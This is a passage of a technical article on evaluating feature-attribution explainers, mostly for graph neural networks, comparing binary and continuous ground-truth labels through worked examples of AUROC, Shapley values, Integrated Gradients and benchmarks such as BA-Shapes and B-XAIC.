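# Binary and continuous ground truth in the evaluation of explanations

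## How an explanation is scored against a reference

Feature attribution methods explain a trained machine-learning model's prediction for one input by giving a number to each part of that input, such as a pixel, a word, a table column or an atom in a molecule. This number, called an attribution, estimates how much the part contributed to the model's output, and the method that produces it is called an explainer. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) write an explainer as a function g that takes a model f and an input x with D features and returns D weights. Engineers use these weights to debug models, and some organisations need them to meet legal requirements to give reasons for automated decisions.

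Explainers often disagree about the same model, and *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to tell which to believe without an outside standard. A benchmark provides one through reference labels, or ground truth, which give the value that its designers treat as the true relevance of each part of the input. An explainer's attributions are real numbers, but the labels in most benchmarks only mark whether a part matters. An explainer can therefore get a perfect score with numbers that have the wrong size, the wrong order among the parts that matter, and sometimes the wrong sign.

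Much of the work on this problem concerns graph neural networks. The input to such a network is a graph, a set of nodes and the edges that join them. In a molecule the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges; in a citation network the nodes are papers. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing it, for instance the type of atom, and in every layer of the network it collects messages from its neighbours and updates its list. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, a benchmark on molecules, write the update of node i as

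zᵢ = ReLU(b + Σⱼ mⱼᵢ)

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of node i, mⱼᵢ is the message from j to i, b is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. After two layers a node's list depends on nodes two steps away, after three layers on nodes three steps away. If the task concerns the whole graph, a final readout step combines all the lists into one output. By then every atom's influence has passed through its neighbours, and nobody can read it off the atom's own final numbers.

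Some graph explainers score each edge, some score each node, and some score each entry in a node's feature list, so benchmarks have to convert the scores to a common form. When an explainer scores only edges, Matuszek and colleagues give each node the sum of its edges' scores. When an explainer scores the entries of a node's feature list, they add up the absolute values, whereas *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) adds the signed values and takes the absolute value of the total. A node whose entries score +2 and −2 gets 4 under the first method and 0 under the second, which could move it from the top of the ranking to the bottom before the explanation is compared with a reference.

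### Kinds of reference label

The simplest reference label is binary. In one dataset of *B-cos GNNs* (2026), each graph has a random background and an attached five-node pattern, called a motif, which is either a "house" or a ring. The five motif nodes are labeled 1 and all background nodes 0. In an image task, *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) similarly labels the pixels that delineate a triangle as positive and the rest as negative. The attributions it tests are continuous values between 0 and 1.

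Graded labels have more than two levels. They may be ordinal, as when a reader marks each word of a review as essential, helpful or irrelevant. These grades can be written as 2, 1 and 0, but an essential word doesn't necessarily count twice as much as a helpful one, so an evaluator can fairly check only the order. With continuous labels, the sizes are meaningful too. For example, if a model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, each input's contribution is its weight times its value, in the units of the output, so an evaluator can check whether an attribution is twice as large as it should be.

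Labels can also have a sign. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from survey data on 25,535 people. A higher age raised the prediction and a higher income ratio lowered it, but a binary label would be 1 for both features.

One can always turn continuous labels into binary ones by choosing a threshold, which requires deciding whether a contribution as small as 0.01 counts. One cannot recover continuous labels from binary ones, because the labels (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) fit contributions of (5, 3, 1, 0, 0) and of (1, 3, 5, 0, 0) equally well. How detailed a benchmark's labels can be depends largely on the type of data. Of the twelve data generators that Lee and colleagues provide, six produce tables with exact numerical labels. Four, including those for every image and text task, have only a mask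 that separates relevant from irrelevant parts. The last two have no reference attributions.

### True to the data, true to the model

In the motif and triangle examples, the designers planted a pattern that the class depends on, so they label that pattern as relevant. These labels are true to the data. But an explainer describes a model, and a model trained on these data may have found another way to the right answer. Labels that are true to the model mark what the model computes, even when it relies on a spurious correlation, as Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) stress in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. The correct labels for the same input can therefore differ between two models.

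Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, show how easily the two kinds can differ. They trained three types of graph network on four synthetic datasets, and the best network of each type classified every graph correctly. In one of the datasets, BA2Motif, the designers attach either a house or a five-node ring to a random graph, and the network has to identify which was attached. A house has six edges, one more than the ring, so the average number of edges per node (the average degree) is 2.08 in every graph with a house and exactly 2 in every graph with a ring. A network can therefore reach an accuracy of 1 by measuring average degree, without detecting the house. The same shortcut exists in three of the four datasets.

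The team then scored the explanations against two sets of binary labels, one marking the planted motif and the other marking the high-degree nodes that push the average up. They used AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On a network called GIN, the explainer Integrated Gradients scored 1.0 against the motif and 0.412 against the high-degree nodes. On a network called GESN, it scored 0.776 against the motif and 1.0 against the high-degree nodes. This probably means that GESN uses the degree and that the explainer reported this correctly. Someone with only the motif labels would have blamed the explainer for the 0.776.

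That reading has a weakness, because it infers what a network learned from the explainers whose reliability is in question. For the third network, GC, the two scores are 0.893 and 0.958, and on this dataset we can hardly tell from them which rule it follows. The existence of the shortcut, however, follows from arithmetic and does not depend on any explainer.

A model's high accuracy therefore does not show that the explanation labels fit it. Lee and colleagues raise a related concern that labels derived by assuming the most accurate possible model may not fit the imperfect models that training produces. The problem is worse for BA2Motif, where even models that are perfect on the test data may not fit the labels. It also affects networks that output an explanation along with their prediction. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026)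 found that such a network can predict optimally while its explanations are unrelated to how it makes its predictions.

Researchers cannot look up what a trained model used to make a prediction. *Zorro* (2021) compares the attempt to asking the model what it was thinking about, and *BAGEL* (2022) acknowledges that, depending on how researchers collect the true explanations, it may remain unclear whether the model used them. Two remedies recur in the literature. One is to set a network's weights by hand so that its decision rule is known. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson use such a hand-built, or white-box, model in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*. The other is to leave the trained model unchanged and measure how it responds when parts of the input are removed.

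The phrase "true to the model or true to the data" goes back to Chen and colleagues, who applied it to attributions, not labels. Their mortality model used age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One attribution method gave body mass index a score of zero, which is true to the model. Another, which is true to the data, gave it some credit because it is correlated with features the model uses. The first answer is the useful one for someone who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan, but a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response may prefer the second.

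### From a known rule to a number

A continuous label requires a definition of "contribution" even when the rule is known completely, either because the task has an explicit formula (a rule-defined task) or because the model is hand-built. Three definitions are the most common, and the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂² can illustrate all of them. At the input (2, 3), the output is 2 · 9 = 18. An absent feature has the value 0.

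The removal effect is the change in the output when one part disappears and the others stay. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write it as

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x \ Sⱼ)

where x \ Sⱼ is the input without part j. Removing x₁ takes the output from 18 to 0, so its effect is 18. Removing x₂ also takes the output to 0, and its effect is 18 too. The two effects add up to 36, twice the output, because each feature gets the full credit for a product that needs both. Redundant features produce the opposite error. If the output is the larger of two inputs and both inputs are 1, removing either one changes nothing, and both get 0 for an output of 1. Liu and colleagues warn for this reason that scores based on removal from a single set of features can be unreliable for highly nonlinear models.

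The Shapley value answers this by averaging over orders. It comes from cooperative game theory, where, as *shapr* (2025) explains, it divides a payoff among players according to what each contributed. In the version for models, the features join one after another in some order R. With M features there are M! orders, and

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(Sᴿ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᴿ)]

where Sᴿ is the set of features that joined before i and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The example has two orders. If x₁ joins first it adds nothing, since x₂ is still 0, and x₂ then adds 18. If x₂ joins first it adds nothing and x₁ adds 18. Each feature therefore gets (0 + 18)/2 = 9, and the values add up to the output. In the case of the two redundant inputs each gets one half.

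Computing an exact Shapley value requires the output for every subset of the features, which means 1,024 subsets for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. If the model expects a full input, one must also define its output v(S) when only the features in a subset S are present. A common choice is the model's average output over inputs that share the values of the features in S, and the Shapley values then add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) explains.

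Integrated Gradients, the explainer in the BA2Motif case, takes a third way. It moves from a starting point x′ to the input x along a straight line and adds up the gradients of the model on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, x′ is (0, 0), and the point a fraction α of the way from x′ to the input is (2α, 3α). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂² = 9α². Its integral from 0 to 1 is 3, and multiplying by the distance 2 gives 6. The gradient with respect to x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 12α². Its integral is 4, and multiplying by the distance 3 gives 12. The total is again 18. With a real network, the integral becomes a sum over steps along the line. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used 50 steps in their experiments.

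The same rule and input have now produced (18, 18), (9, 9) and (6, 12). The first pair over-counts, but each of the other two adds up to exactly the output. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) contains proofs that Integrated Gradients and a form of the Shapley value are each the only method that satisfies a particular list of axioms, and researchers disagree about which list to adopt. The choice of method does not affect binary labels here, since all three pairs become (1, 1), and this may be part of their appeal. It does affect them in the example with two redundant inputs, where the removal effect marks both as irrelevant and the Shapley value marks both as relevant.

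The starting point x′ is the baseline, the input that stands for "this part is absent". All three definitions need one or something that does its job, and the choice changes the numbers. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ, Chen and colleagues give the contribution of feature i, in the version that is true to the model, as

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the feature's average. They work through f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with averages of 0 and independent features, which gives contributions of 1, 2 and 3. Now change one thing and let the average of x₃ be 2. The model is the same and so is the input, but the contribution of x₃ becomes 3 · (1 − 2) = −3. A sign belongs to a comparison, and it can flip when the comparison does.

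Zero is a popular baseline, and in some settings it clearly means absence. Matuszek and colleagues build their networks so that an atom whose numbers are all 0 can neither send nor receive messages, as if it were not there. In other settings zero is itself information, and Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of 0, which matters a great deal to a prediction about a patient's heart. A method that treats 0 as absence will tend to give that heart rate no credit. For medical data, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) looks for baselines that a clinician would accept as absence.

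### Scores for yes/no labels

The most common score for comparing an explanation with binary labels is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant part has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen irrelevant part, with ties counting half. For example, if four parts have attributions (4, 1, 2, 0) and the first two are relevant, there are four pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant part. The relevant part has the higher attribution in every pair except 1 against 2, so AUROC is 0.75. Only the order of the attributions matters, so replacing the 4 with 4,000 doesn't change the score.

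AUROC can be computed only if the reference marks at least one part as important and at least one as unimportant. Matuszek and colleagues therefore leave out molecules that consist entirely of the motif. For molecules without the motif, they instead check that no atom's attribution is an outlier.

To calculate average precision, one goes down the ranking from the top, computes precision at each relevant part, and averages the results. Precision is the share of relevant parts among all parts down to that point. In the example the order is relevant, irrelevant, relevant, irrelevant, so precision is 1/1 at the first relevant part and 2/3 at the second, and the average is 0.83. The difference from AUROC becomes large when relevant parts are rare. If there is one relevant edge and a hundred irrelevant ones, and five irrelevant edges rank above the relevant one, AUROC is 0.95 but average precision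 is 1/6, or 0.17. The lower score is closer to the experience of a user who reads the list from the top and meets five irrelevant edges first. Nerini and colleagues add the area under the precision–recall curve, which is closely related to average precision, because irrelevant edges vastly outnumber relevant ones in their graphs.

Some benchmarks measure overlap. *B-cos GNNs* takes the five nodes with the highest attributions and divides the number they share with the motif by the number of distinct nodes in the two sets. If four of the five belong to a five-node motif, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* keeps binary labels but accounts for magnitude by reporting the fraction of the total attribution that falls outside the relevant region. Assigning a large attribution to an irrelevant part therefore worsens the score, but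 how the explainer divides the rest among the relevant parts doesn't affect it.

### Scores for graded labels

Kendall's tau compares two lists pair by pair. A pair of parts is concordant if both lists put the two in the same order and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. The version tau-b allows for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂))

Here C and D count the concordant and discordant pairs, n₀ is the number of all pairs, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and the second list. Spearman's rho replaces the values in each list by their ranks and computes the ordinary correlation of those ranks. Both coefficients run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order, and both suit ordinal labels because neither uses magnitude. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) also applies them to evaluations, to check whether one without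 ground truth agrees with one that has it.

Pearson's correlation measures how close the attribution and label values lie to a straight line with positive slope. Liu and colleagues use it to compare attributions with exact Shapley values. It is sensitive to relative sizes, but multiplying all attributions by ten, or adding ten to each, leaves it unchanged. An explainer that assigns 10 to every irrelevant part can therefore have a perfect Pearson correlation. Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared difference between attribution and label, and it is 0 only if every attribution is right in the units of the output. Lee and colleagues use its square wherever they have exact labels. It is unfair to an explainer that isn't designed to produce values in those units, such as one that only returns weights between 0 and 1.

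Two further scores come from research on visual attention and compare shares. Both presuppose values that are not negative and lists that each sum to 1. SIM adds up, over all parts, the smaller of the two shares:

SIM(e, g) = Σⱼ min(eⱼ, gⱼ)

where e stands for the attributions and g for the reference. It is 1 if the two divisions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

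KL = Σⱼ gⱼ · log(gⱼ / eⱼ)

is 0 for identical divisions and grows without limit as the explainer's share for a relevant part approaches zero. To keep the result finite, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add a small constant ε to the explainer's share and another inside the logarithm. This constant is not innocent. If the true contributions are (5, 3, 1) and an explainer returns (6, 3, 0), the divergence is 0.42 with ε = 0.001 and 2.21 with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ (natural logarithms).

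### One example under every score

Suppose five parts have true contributions (5, 3, 1, 0, 0), so their binary labels are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Explainer A returns the true values. Explainer B returns (1, 3, 5, 0, 0), which reverses the order of the relevant parts. Explainer C returns (90, 2, 1, 0, 0), which has the right order but gives the first part 97% of the total instead of the true 56%.

| Score | A | B | C | Unaffected by |
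|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 1 | size, and order among the relevant parts |
| Average precision | 1 | 1 | 1 | size, and order among the relevant parts |
| Fraction outside the relevant parts | 0 | 0 | 0 | division among the relevant parts |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | size |
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | size |
| Pearson's correlation | 1 | 0.15 | 0.84 | a common factor or offset |
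| Root-mean-square error | 0 | 2.53 | 38.0 | – |
| The same error, on shares | 0 | 0.28 | 0.24 | the total |
| SIM, on shares | 1 | 0.56 | 0.59 | the total |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, on shares | 0 | 0.72 | 0.86 | the total |

B's value in the fourth row comes from counting pairs. The five parts make ten pairs, one of which (the two zeros) is tied in both lists. Of the other nine, B has six in the right order and three in the wrong order, so its value is (6 − 3)/9 = 1/3.

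No score based on the binary labels distinguishes the three explainers. All three also satisfy Nerini and colleagues' axiom that every important edge must have a larger absolute attribution than every unimportant one. Matuszek and colleagues state that they evaluate whether explainers rank the nodes properly, and that a user may also care about other things, such as how easy it is to set a threshold.

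Continuous labels expose the errors in B and C, but they don't settle which is worse. C scores better on Pearson's correlation, SIM and both rank coefficients. B scores better on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because C gives the second and third parts almost nothing. On root-mean-square error, B scores much better with the raw values, but C scores slightly better once both lists sum to 1. Even with continuous labels, somebody still has to decide which kind of error counts.

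This happens with real explainers too. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared six of them on silhouettes of artificial birds, with removal effects as the reference. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, came first on their variant of AUROC (0.932) and on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (1.217), but last on SIM (0.293). In their explanation, LIME scores well on AUROC because it first cuts the image into segments and so gives the background little or no weight, but it scores poorly on SIM because it divides the credit wrongly among the parts of the bird. The SIM ranking deserves some caution, because even the best explainers averaged only 0.380, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 across images.

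The scores do not discard sign, so it needs separate treatment. Suppose the true contributions are (5, −3, 1, 0, 0) and an explainer returns exactly these numbers. The second part is relevant, but its attribution ranks below the zeros, so AUROC against the labels (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) falls to 0.67 even though the explanation is correct. Benchmarks avoid this by taking absolute values first, as *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* does and as the axiom of Nerini and colleagues prescribes. But absolute values also hide errors in sign. An explainer that returns (5, 3, 1, 0, 0) indicates that the second part raised the output, when it actually lowered it. With the signs kept, this explanation has a tau-b of 0.33 and a Pearson correlation of 0.46, but if absolute values are taken of both the explanation and the reference, it gets a perfect result on every score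 in the table.

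## Benchmarks that mark each part as relevant or not

Most graph benchmarks get their binary labels from a motif, such as a house-shaped group of nodes, that their designers plant in a random graph. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues introduced two widely used datasets of this kind, BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, in 2019. The same paper introduced GNNExplainer, which searches for a small part of the graph that is enough for the network to make the same prediction.

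*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) describes how two of these benchmarks, BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, are built. BA-Shapes starts with a random graph of 300 nodes. The designers attach 80 five-node houses at random places, then add some random edges as noise. The network has to classify each node as the top of a house, a shoulder, a bottom corner, or not part of a house. When an explainer scores the edges that led the network to call a node a shoulder, the ground truth marks the six edges of that node's house as relevant. Tree-Cycles uses a balanced binary tree of eight levels instead of the random graph, and 80 six-node rings instead of the houses. The network only has to distinguish ring nodes from tree nodes.

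ShapeGGen, a generator that Agarwal, Queen and colleagues published in 2023 with their GraphXAI library, produces such datasets in a size the user chooses. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) object in *B-XAIC Dataset* that ShapeGGen's graphs, like other synthetic ones, lack the complexity and noise of real data. GraphXAI also contains datasets of real molecules, including one where the class is whether a molecule has a benzene ring. Chemists know which atoms form the ring, so they can mark them. The relevant atoms are less clear in the older MUTAG data, because the classes come from laboratory tests for mutations and the results may depend on more than the chemical groups that the labels mark.

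### Motifs found in existing data

Because expert labels are scarce, *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for motifs in molecular datasets. It uses Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, which first colours every atom by element, then repeatedly recolours each atom based on the colours of its neighbours. After three rounds, two atoms have the same colour only if the procedure can't distinguish their surroundings up to three bonds away. An ordinary graph network with three layers can't tell such atoms apart either. A network like GIN can, in principle, learn a motif that the colouring picks out.

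The team looks for a colour that is much more common in one class than in the other and discards the molecules that break the pattern, so that the colour occurs in every remaining molecule of one class and in none of the other. It gives the label 1 to each atom with that colour and to the atom's surroundings. The team has released 15 datasets of 901 to 5,872 molecules each, and its code can generate over 2,000 more. The labelled patterns do not necessarily have a chemical meaning.

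This filter guarantees that the marked motif separates the classes, but other shortcuts may remain. Results on the "november" dataset give some reason to worry about this. GIN classified the test molecules perfectly, and the explainer CAM, which splits the network's output into one term per atom, had an average AUROC of 1.000. Saliency, which takes the size of the gradient at each atom, had 0.018, so it gave the marked atoms almost the lowest values in the molecule. Both explainers describe the same network, and we can't tell from the labels alone whether the gradients mislead or respond to something outside the motif. CAM came first on 13 of the collection's 15 datasets. In a rank-based significance test, Fontanesi and colleagues could not distinguish the other three explainers from random scores.

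### Rules on molecules

B-XAIC starts from the rule instead of searching for one. Proszewska and colleagues took 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and wrote seven yes/no tasks:

- Does the molecule contain boron?
- Does it contain phosphorus?
- Does it contain any halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine)?
- Does it contain an indole, a structure of two fused rings with nine atoms?
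- Does it contain any of the PAINS patterns, 480 structures known to cause false alarms in drug screening?
- Does it have more than four rings?
- Does it have a ring with more than six atoms?

A program applies the rule and marks the atoms and bonds involved.

For molecules without the pattern, the benchmark checks for outliers, as *WOMBAT* does. It takes the range of the middle half of the attributions and counts an atom as an outlier if its attribution lies more than 1.5 times that range beyond either end. The molecule scores 1 if it has no outliers and 0 otherwise. Some of the results for GIN, averaged over the tasks, are:

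| Explainer | AUROC for atoms, pattern present | Share of molecules without outliers, pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The two gradient methods are the best at finding a pattern, but they also highlight atoms in most molecules that don't contain one. The right-hand column has to be read alongside the left-hand one, because an explainer that gave every atom the same number would score a perfect 1 in the right-hand column. The right-hand values also depend on the cutoff. GNNExplainer's 0.68 becomes 0.36 with a multiplier of 1 and 0.98 with a multiplier of 3, although the order of the explainers changes little.

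Proszewska and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the explainers, since GIN reaches an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) above 0.92 on every task. This is weaker evidence for the large-ring task, because only 5.68% of the molecules have such a ring. A classifier that always predicted "no" would get about 0.916 on the same weighted score, and GIN gets 0.930. If both classes count equally, GIN's score on that task is 0.70, so the network has only partly learned the rule that determines which atoms are marked.

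For five of the tasks, the team also turned the marked atoms into carbon to test whether the network needs them. F1 fell from 99.8% to 0 for boron, from 99.3% to 8.6% for indoles, and from 94.0% to 39.6% for PAINS. This is good evidence that the network uses something in the marked region, at least outside PAINS. But the team changed all the marked atoms at once, so the test can't show that the network needs each of them.

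All seven tasks are classifications, and Proszewska and colleagues leave regression targets, such as continuous ring statistics, to future work. Yes/no labels lose information in the ring-counting task. About 70% of the molecules have four rings or fewer, yet only 1.34% are treated as having nothing to mark. An atom in a three-ring molecule can therefore have the same label, 1, as an atom in a five-ring molecule, even though removing the atom's ring would change the answer only in the five-ring molecule.

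### The case for yes or no

The best argument for binary labels is that the benchmark's construction supports nothing finer. Anyone can check which six edges belong to a planted house, but nothing in the construction gives a roof edge a weight of 0.2 and a wall edge 0.1. A trained network may well weight the two differently, but those weights would be a property of the network, and a designer who put such weights in the reference in advance would be making them up.

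The same reasoning applies outside graphs. In the triangle task of *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026), the designers had no reason to mark one corner as more important than another. Likewise, someone who plants a signal in a time series can mark little more than the time steps it covers.

Binary labels lose very little in the simplest tasks. Suppose a molecule contains one indole and the rule requires all nine of its atoms. Removing any one of them changes the answer from yes to no, so each has a removal effect of 1. The Shapley value divides the credit equally, so each atom gets 1/9. Under both definitions, the nine atoms have equal values and everything else has 0, so a graded label would differ from the binary one only by a constant factor.

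Explainers also score atoms on different scales. On molecules without the pattern, Proszewska and colleagues saw one method give every atom a value near zero and another give every atom about 4.5, so neither singled out an atom. These two explanations would score very differently against a reference in fixed units, but the same on a test of order or outliers. Proszewska and colleagues describe B-XAIC as a unit test, and argue that an explainer that fails to recover such simple rules isn't ready for harder questions. That is a sensible reason to begin with binary labels, but less clearly a reason to use only them.

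### When part of the motif is enough

The argument assumes that the planted motif is what the network uses. Himmelhuber and colleagues tested this on BA-Shapes by giving a trained three-layer network only parts of the graph. For shoulder nodes, the network nearly always predicted the right class when given only the house, only the triangle that forms its roof, or only the square below it. An explainer that reports only the triangle may therefore describe the network correctly, but the reference would still count the other three edges of the house as missed.

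The team also measured the entropy of the prediction, which is 0 when the network gives one class all the probability and grows as the probability spreads across classes. If the house were the ideal explanation, it should give lower entropy than the trivial alternatives. For shoulder nodes, the average was 0.96 with the house and 0.93 with everything within the network's reach. For top nodes, it was 1.21 with the house, barely lower than the 1.25 with the node on its own. The same motif seems to work much better as an explanation for some nodes than for others, even though the benchmark gives all of them the same kind of label.

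Himmelhuber and colleagues propose searching for the label instead. Their method tries several motifs around a node and keeps the one that best combines a correct prediction, low entropy and small size. This shifts the labels from being true to the data towards being true to the model. A new network may therefore need new labels, and the labels depend on how a network responds to fragments unlike anything it saw in training.

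*When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes related pitfalls, including redundant evidence. If a graph contains two patterns and either is enough to determine the class, a network can learn one and ignore the other. A correct explanation then leaves out half of the parts that the benchmark marks as relevant. A hand-built network avoids this problem because we know which patterns it uses.

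Scores also depend on the metric and the number of edges kept. GNNExplainer's AUROC for shoulder nodes was 0.98, but the area under its precision–recall curve, which penalizes false positives more heavily when relevant edges are rare, was only 0.51. Researchers commonly kept six edges on BA-Shapes because they knew that a house has six, but nobody would know the right number for real data. GNNExplainer recovered 51% of the house around a shoulder node with six edges and 82% with twenty. A subgraph shown to a user is meant to preserve the network's prediction, but for 66% of the top nodes, the network predicted a different class from the six-edge subgraph than from the full graph.

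### Rules that contain "or"

In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) wrote 16 rules about which chemical fragments a molecule must or must not contain to "bind" to an imaginary protein, such as "fluoride and carbonyl" or "ether or no alkyne". Some of the rules allow alternatives, so a molecule can have redundant reasons to bind. They trained two kinds of graph network on molecules labelled by these rules and explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients.

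For a required fragment, the team labels its atoms 1 and all other atoms 0, then computes AUROC. For a forbidden fragment, whose atoms should lower the output, they reverse the sign of every attribution before doing the same. They then average the two results. The labels therefore indicate whether a fragment's atoms should raise or lower the output, but not by how much.

If the rule is "A or B" and a molecule contains both fragments, the reference could reasonably mark A alone, B alone, or both. McCloskey and colleagues compute the score under each labelling and keep the highest. Suppose that A and B have two atoms each and the molecule has six others. The network uses only A, so the explainer gives A's atoms 0.4 each, B's atoms 0, and the other six slightly more than 0. If the reference marks both fragments, A's atoms score higher than the six others but B's atoms score lower, so AUROC is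 0.5, no better than chance. If it marks only A, AUROC is 1, and they keep this score. They treat several copies of the same fragment in the same way.

Taking the best score across the three labellings is fair to a network that uses only one alternative, but it inflates scores, so that even random attributions will score above 0.5 on average. The method also doesn't check which alternative the network used, so an explainer that points to A gets a perfect score even if the network relied on B.

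Despite this allowance, the scores were often low. For the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", one network classified new molecules almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, but its attributions scored only 0.70. Either the explainer or the network could have caused the low score. To find out which, the team changed molecules at atoms with misplaced attributions. In one case they inserted a carbon atom between the amine and the ring atoms that had wrongly received credit. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability of binding fell from 0.97 to 0.20. They found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution score. This result doesn't depend on trusting Integrated Gradients, because the predictions themselves were wrong. The networks had not learned the rules, which partly explains the low scores.

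An appendix to B-XAIC takes another approach to alternatives and calculates numbers from the rule itself. For any set S of atoms that remain in the molecule, Proszewska and colleagues define

ν(S) = 1 if the remaining atoms satisfy the rule, and 0 otherwise

and compute the exact Shapley values of ν. No network is involved. Take a rule that a molecule satisfies through atoms a and b together or through atom c alone. The three atoms can join in six orders. Atom c gets the credit unless a and b have both joined before it, so it gets 4/6. Atom a gets the credit only in the order b, a, c, and atom b only in the order a, b, c, so each gets 1/6.

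| Reference | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the rule | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The removal effects are all zero because either alternative is enough on its own. So a yes/no task can have graded labels once someone has chosen a definition of contribution, but the choice matters far more here than it did for a single indole. The team leaves out ring counting, where exact computation is feasible only for molecules with up to about 20 ring atoms.

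They used the same method on the trained GIN, with molecules small enough to compute the network's Shapley values exactly. Scored against the atoms that the rule marks, these values had an average AUROC of 1.00 for the three element tasks and 0.98 for indoles, but only 0.77 for PAINS. For one PAINS molecule it was 0.10. Because the values are exact, approximation error cannot explain this gap. Either the network also relies on unmarked atoms, or Shapley values do not correctly summarize what it does. In both cases, an explainer that estimates Shapley values should not be expected to score perfectly against the binary labels.

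### Removing the marked edges and retraining

Several of these tests feed a network damaged graphs, and a prediction may change merely because the network has never seen such graphs before. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, deal with this by training the network further. They remove a fraction t of the edges, starting with those that an explainer ranks highest, from both the training and the test graphs. They then fine-tune the network on the damaged training graphs and measure its accuracy on the damaged test graphs:

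GInX(t) = 1 − accuracy after removing the fraction t

If the score stays low, the edges that remain still contain enough information about the class.

The same procedure can test the reference labels. Amara and colleagues removed edges in three separate runs, starting with the marked edges, starting with the unmarked edges, and in random order. On the five datasets with labels, removing the marked edges first reduced accuracy, while removing the unmarked edges first did no noticeable harm. This supports the labels, but on every dataset except Benzene, random removal did about as much damage as removing the marked edges first. The team suggests that random removal always removes a few marked edges, and that losing even a few can cause this much damage because the informative edges depend on one another. Informative edges may also be correlated with some of the unmarked ones.

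Part of the similarity comes from the size of the removal steps. In MUTAG only 3.9% of the edges are marked, and the procedure removes edges in steps of 10%. The first step therefore removes every marked edge along with a larger number of unmarked ones, and after that the order is random even when marked edges go first. In BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset in which 6.5% of the edges are marked, the two curves separated at the start. Accuracy fell sharply after the first 10% of edges were removed when the marked edges went first, but began to fall only after 20% with random removal. This explanation does not apply to BA2Motif, where 22% of the edges are marked.

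A fine-tuned network also differs from the one the explainer described, and it can learn to use edges that the original did not. The retraining test therefore measures whether labels are true to the data more than whether they are true to a particular model.

Amara and colleagues use the same curve to check the order of the edges, which binary labels cannot do among the marked ones. Their EdgeRank score is

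EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) · [GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)], for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

A loss of accuracy counts more the earlier it comes. If removing the top 10% of edges lowers accuracy by 0.3 and removing more has no further effect, the score is 0.3. If the same drop comes between 50% and 60% of edges removed, the score is 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15. By this measure, GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer ordered edges well, while gradient methods and Occlusion, which removes one part at a time, ordered them poorly.

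This score doesn't require graded labels, which makes it attractive for data without a known rule. But it mixes how early accuracy falls with how far it falls. If removing the first 10% of an explainer's edges lowers accuracy by 0.15, and removing the rest lowers it no further, that explainer also scores 0.15, the same as the one that found a loss twice as large much too late. Redundant edges cause another problem. If two edges carry the same information, accuracy falls only once both are removed, so an explainer that correctly ranks both at the top can score lower when they are removed in different steps.

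## Graph networks built by hand, with labels still yes or no

A low score for an explainer is easier to interpret if the network was built by hand. The network isn't trained, so it can't learn a shortcut such as the average degree in BA2Motif, and its designers can work out from the weights which parts of the input affect the answer.

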